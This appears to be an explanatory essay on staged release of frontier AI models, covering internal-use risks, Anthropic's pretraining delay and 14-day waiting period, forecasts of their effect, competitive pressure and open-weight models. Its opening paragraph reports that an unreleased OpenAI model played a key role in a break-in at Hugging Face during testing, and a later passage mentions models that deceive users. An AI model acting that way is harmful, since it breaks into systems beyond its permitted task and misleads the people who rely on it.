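A model can do harm before any customer has used it. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later deactivated the model. A staged release that began with trusted customers would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during the company's own testing.

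Withholding a model from the public doesn't make it safe if the company's staff keep using it. Explaining the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". The natural answer is to treat internal use as the first stage of release, with its own tests and limits. OpenAI does this by running blocking evaluations before wide internal use, and it isolated its testing systems more thoroughly after the break-in.

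Internal use carries another risk, which grows as AI does more AI research. A company could use each new model to build the next one, so a hidden fault might influence several generations of models before outsiders saw any of them. Faster research would also leave less time to find the fault.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two measures to address these internal risks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the announcement as a sequel to Amodei's September essay. The company delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it.

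Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model did not affect products already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

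The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and Amodei has proposed that AI companies in general wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is a short first stage inside the laboratory, when a company can study the model before depending on it.

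### How much time the delays buy

Critics think these measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this comparison, Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

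The effect on progress could be smaller still. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used in his model of racing labs, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). One plausible reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so much of the research for the next model will still happen on time.

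The waiting period has a larger effect in a related forecast, partly because it applies to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In this forecast, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

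| Measure | Length | What it postpones | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | at least six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Amodei's proposal for the industry | 60 days per frontier model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The first estimate concerns a different level of ability, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. None of the three is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slower progress would provide. If the effect of a 60-day wait grew in proportion to its length, a year's delay would require a wait of about six months after each model.

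These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also cover only some of the reasons for a delay. If 100 people spend six weeks on safety instead of capabilities, they do more than 11 person-years of work, and its value depends on what they fix. A two-day delay could be enough for a company to discover a serious fault before launch, but even two years would achieve little if it did no safety work. A better measure of Anthropic's delay would be whether the January training run starts with stronger security and the resulting model deceives users less often. The company has not published targets for either.

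Lifland and his colleagues disagree with Amodei about how much time the safety work needs. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the United States can't slow down for that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and argues that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Staged release is more useful if he is right, because a stage of a few weeks is long enough to find a fault that engineers know how to fix, but too short to solve a problem that needs a decade of research.

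### Will rivals wait?

A company that stages its releases may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the pause could use up half its lead.

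Events in 2026 partly support both sides of this objection. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. In November, Anthropic slowed down. Each company acted without a promise that the other would do the same, although both were preparing to go public. But neither waited for the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic had planned to be starting to train its next model.

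Amodei argues that careful practices can spread through competition. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this can work but objects that Anthropic's success also encourages rivals to build powerful AI faster. It also depends on recruits and customers noticing the practice. They can easily see a cancelled launch but are less likely to know how carefully a company watched its first 10,000 users.

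A law would reduce the disadvantage of waiting, at least among companies in the same country. Amodei wants American legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The legislation he wants would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the development of the most capable models. Without such a law, companies are likely to keep their release stages short. Under the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, some commitments already depend on what rivals do.

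### Models that anyone can download

The clearest limit of staged release is with *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers can't roll back such a release, because they can't delete copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model indefinitely, citing the irreversibility of release as a reason for caution. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," said Sam Altman, its chief executive (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The OECD added the model to its monitor of AI incidents and hazards because its release could plausibly lead to harm (*OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the weights that August, after retraining a copy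 to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Before releasing the weights, a developer can also offer a model on its own servers for a few months, so that it can still withdraw the model if ordinary users find faults.

Open-weight models also limit how long restricting other models is useful. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate may be higher partly because companies have stronger models that the public can't use. If the gap is three months and a company restricts a model for six, an equally capable model will be free to download for the second half of that time.

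Even a short restriction can help if defenders use the time well. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, where the danger of misuse is greatest. By that estimate, the organizations that received Mythos Preview in April had until about October or November before attackers could download a similar model. They could fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital outside the programme would benefit only if its software suppliers were part of the programme and the hospital installed their fixes.
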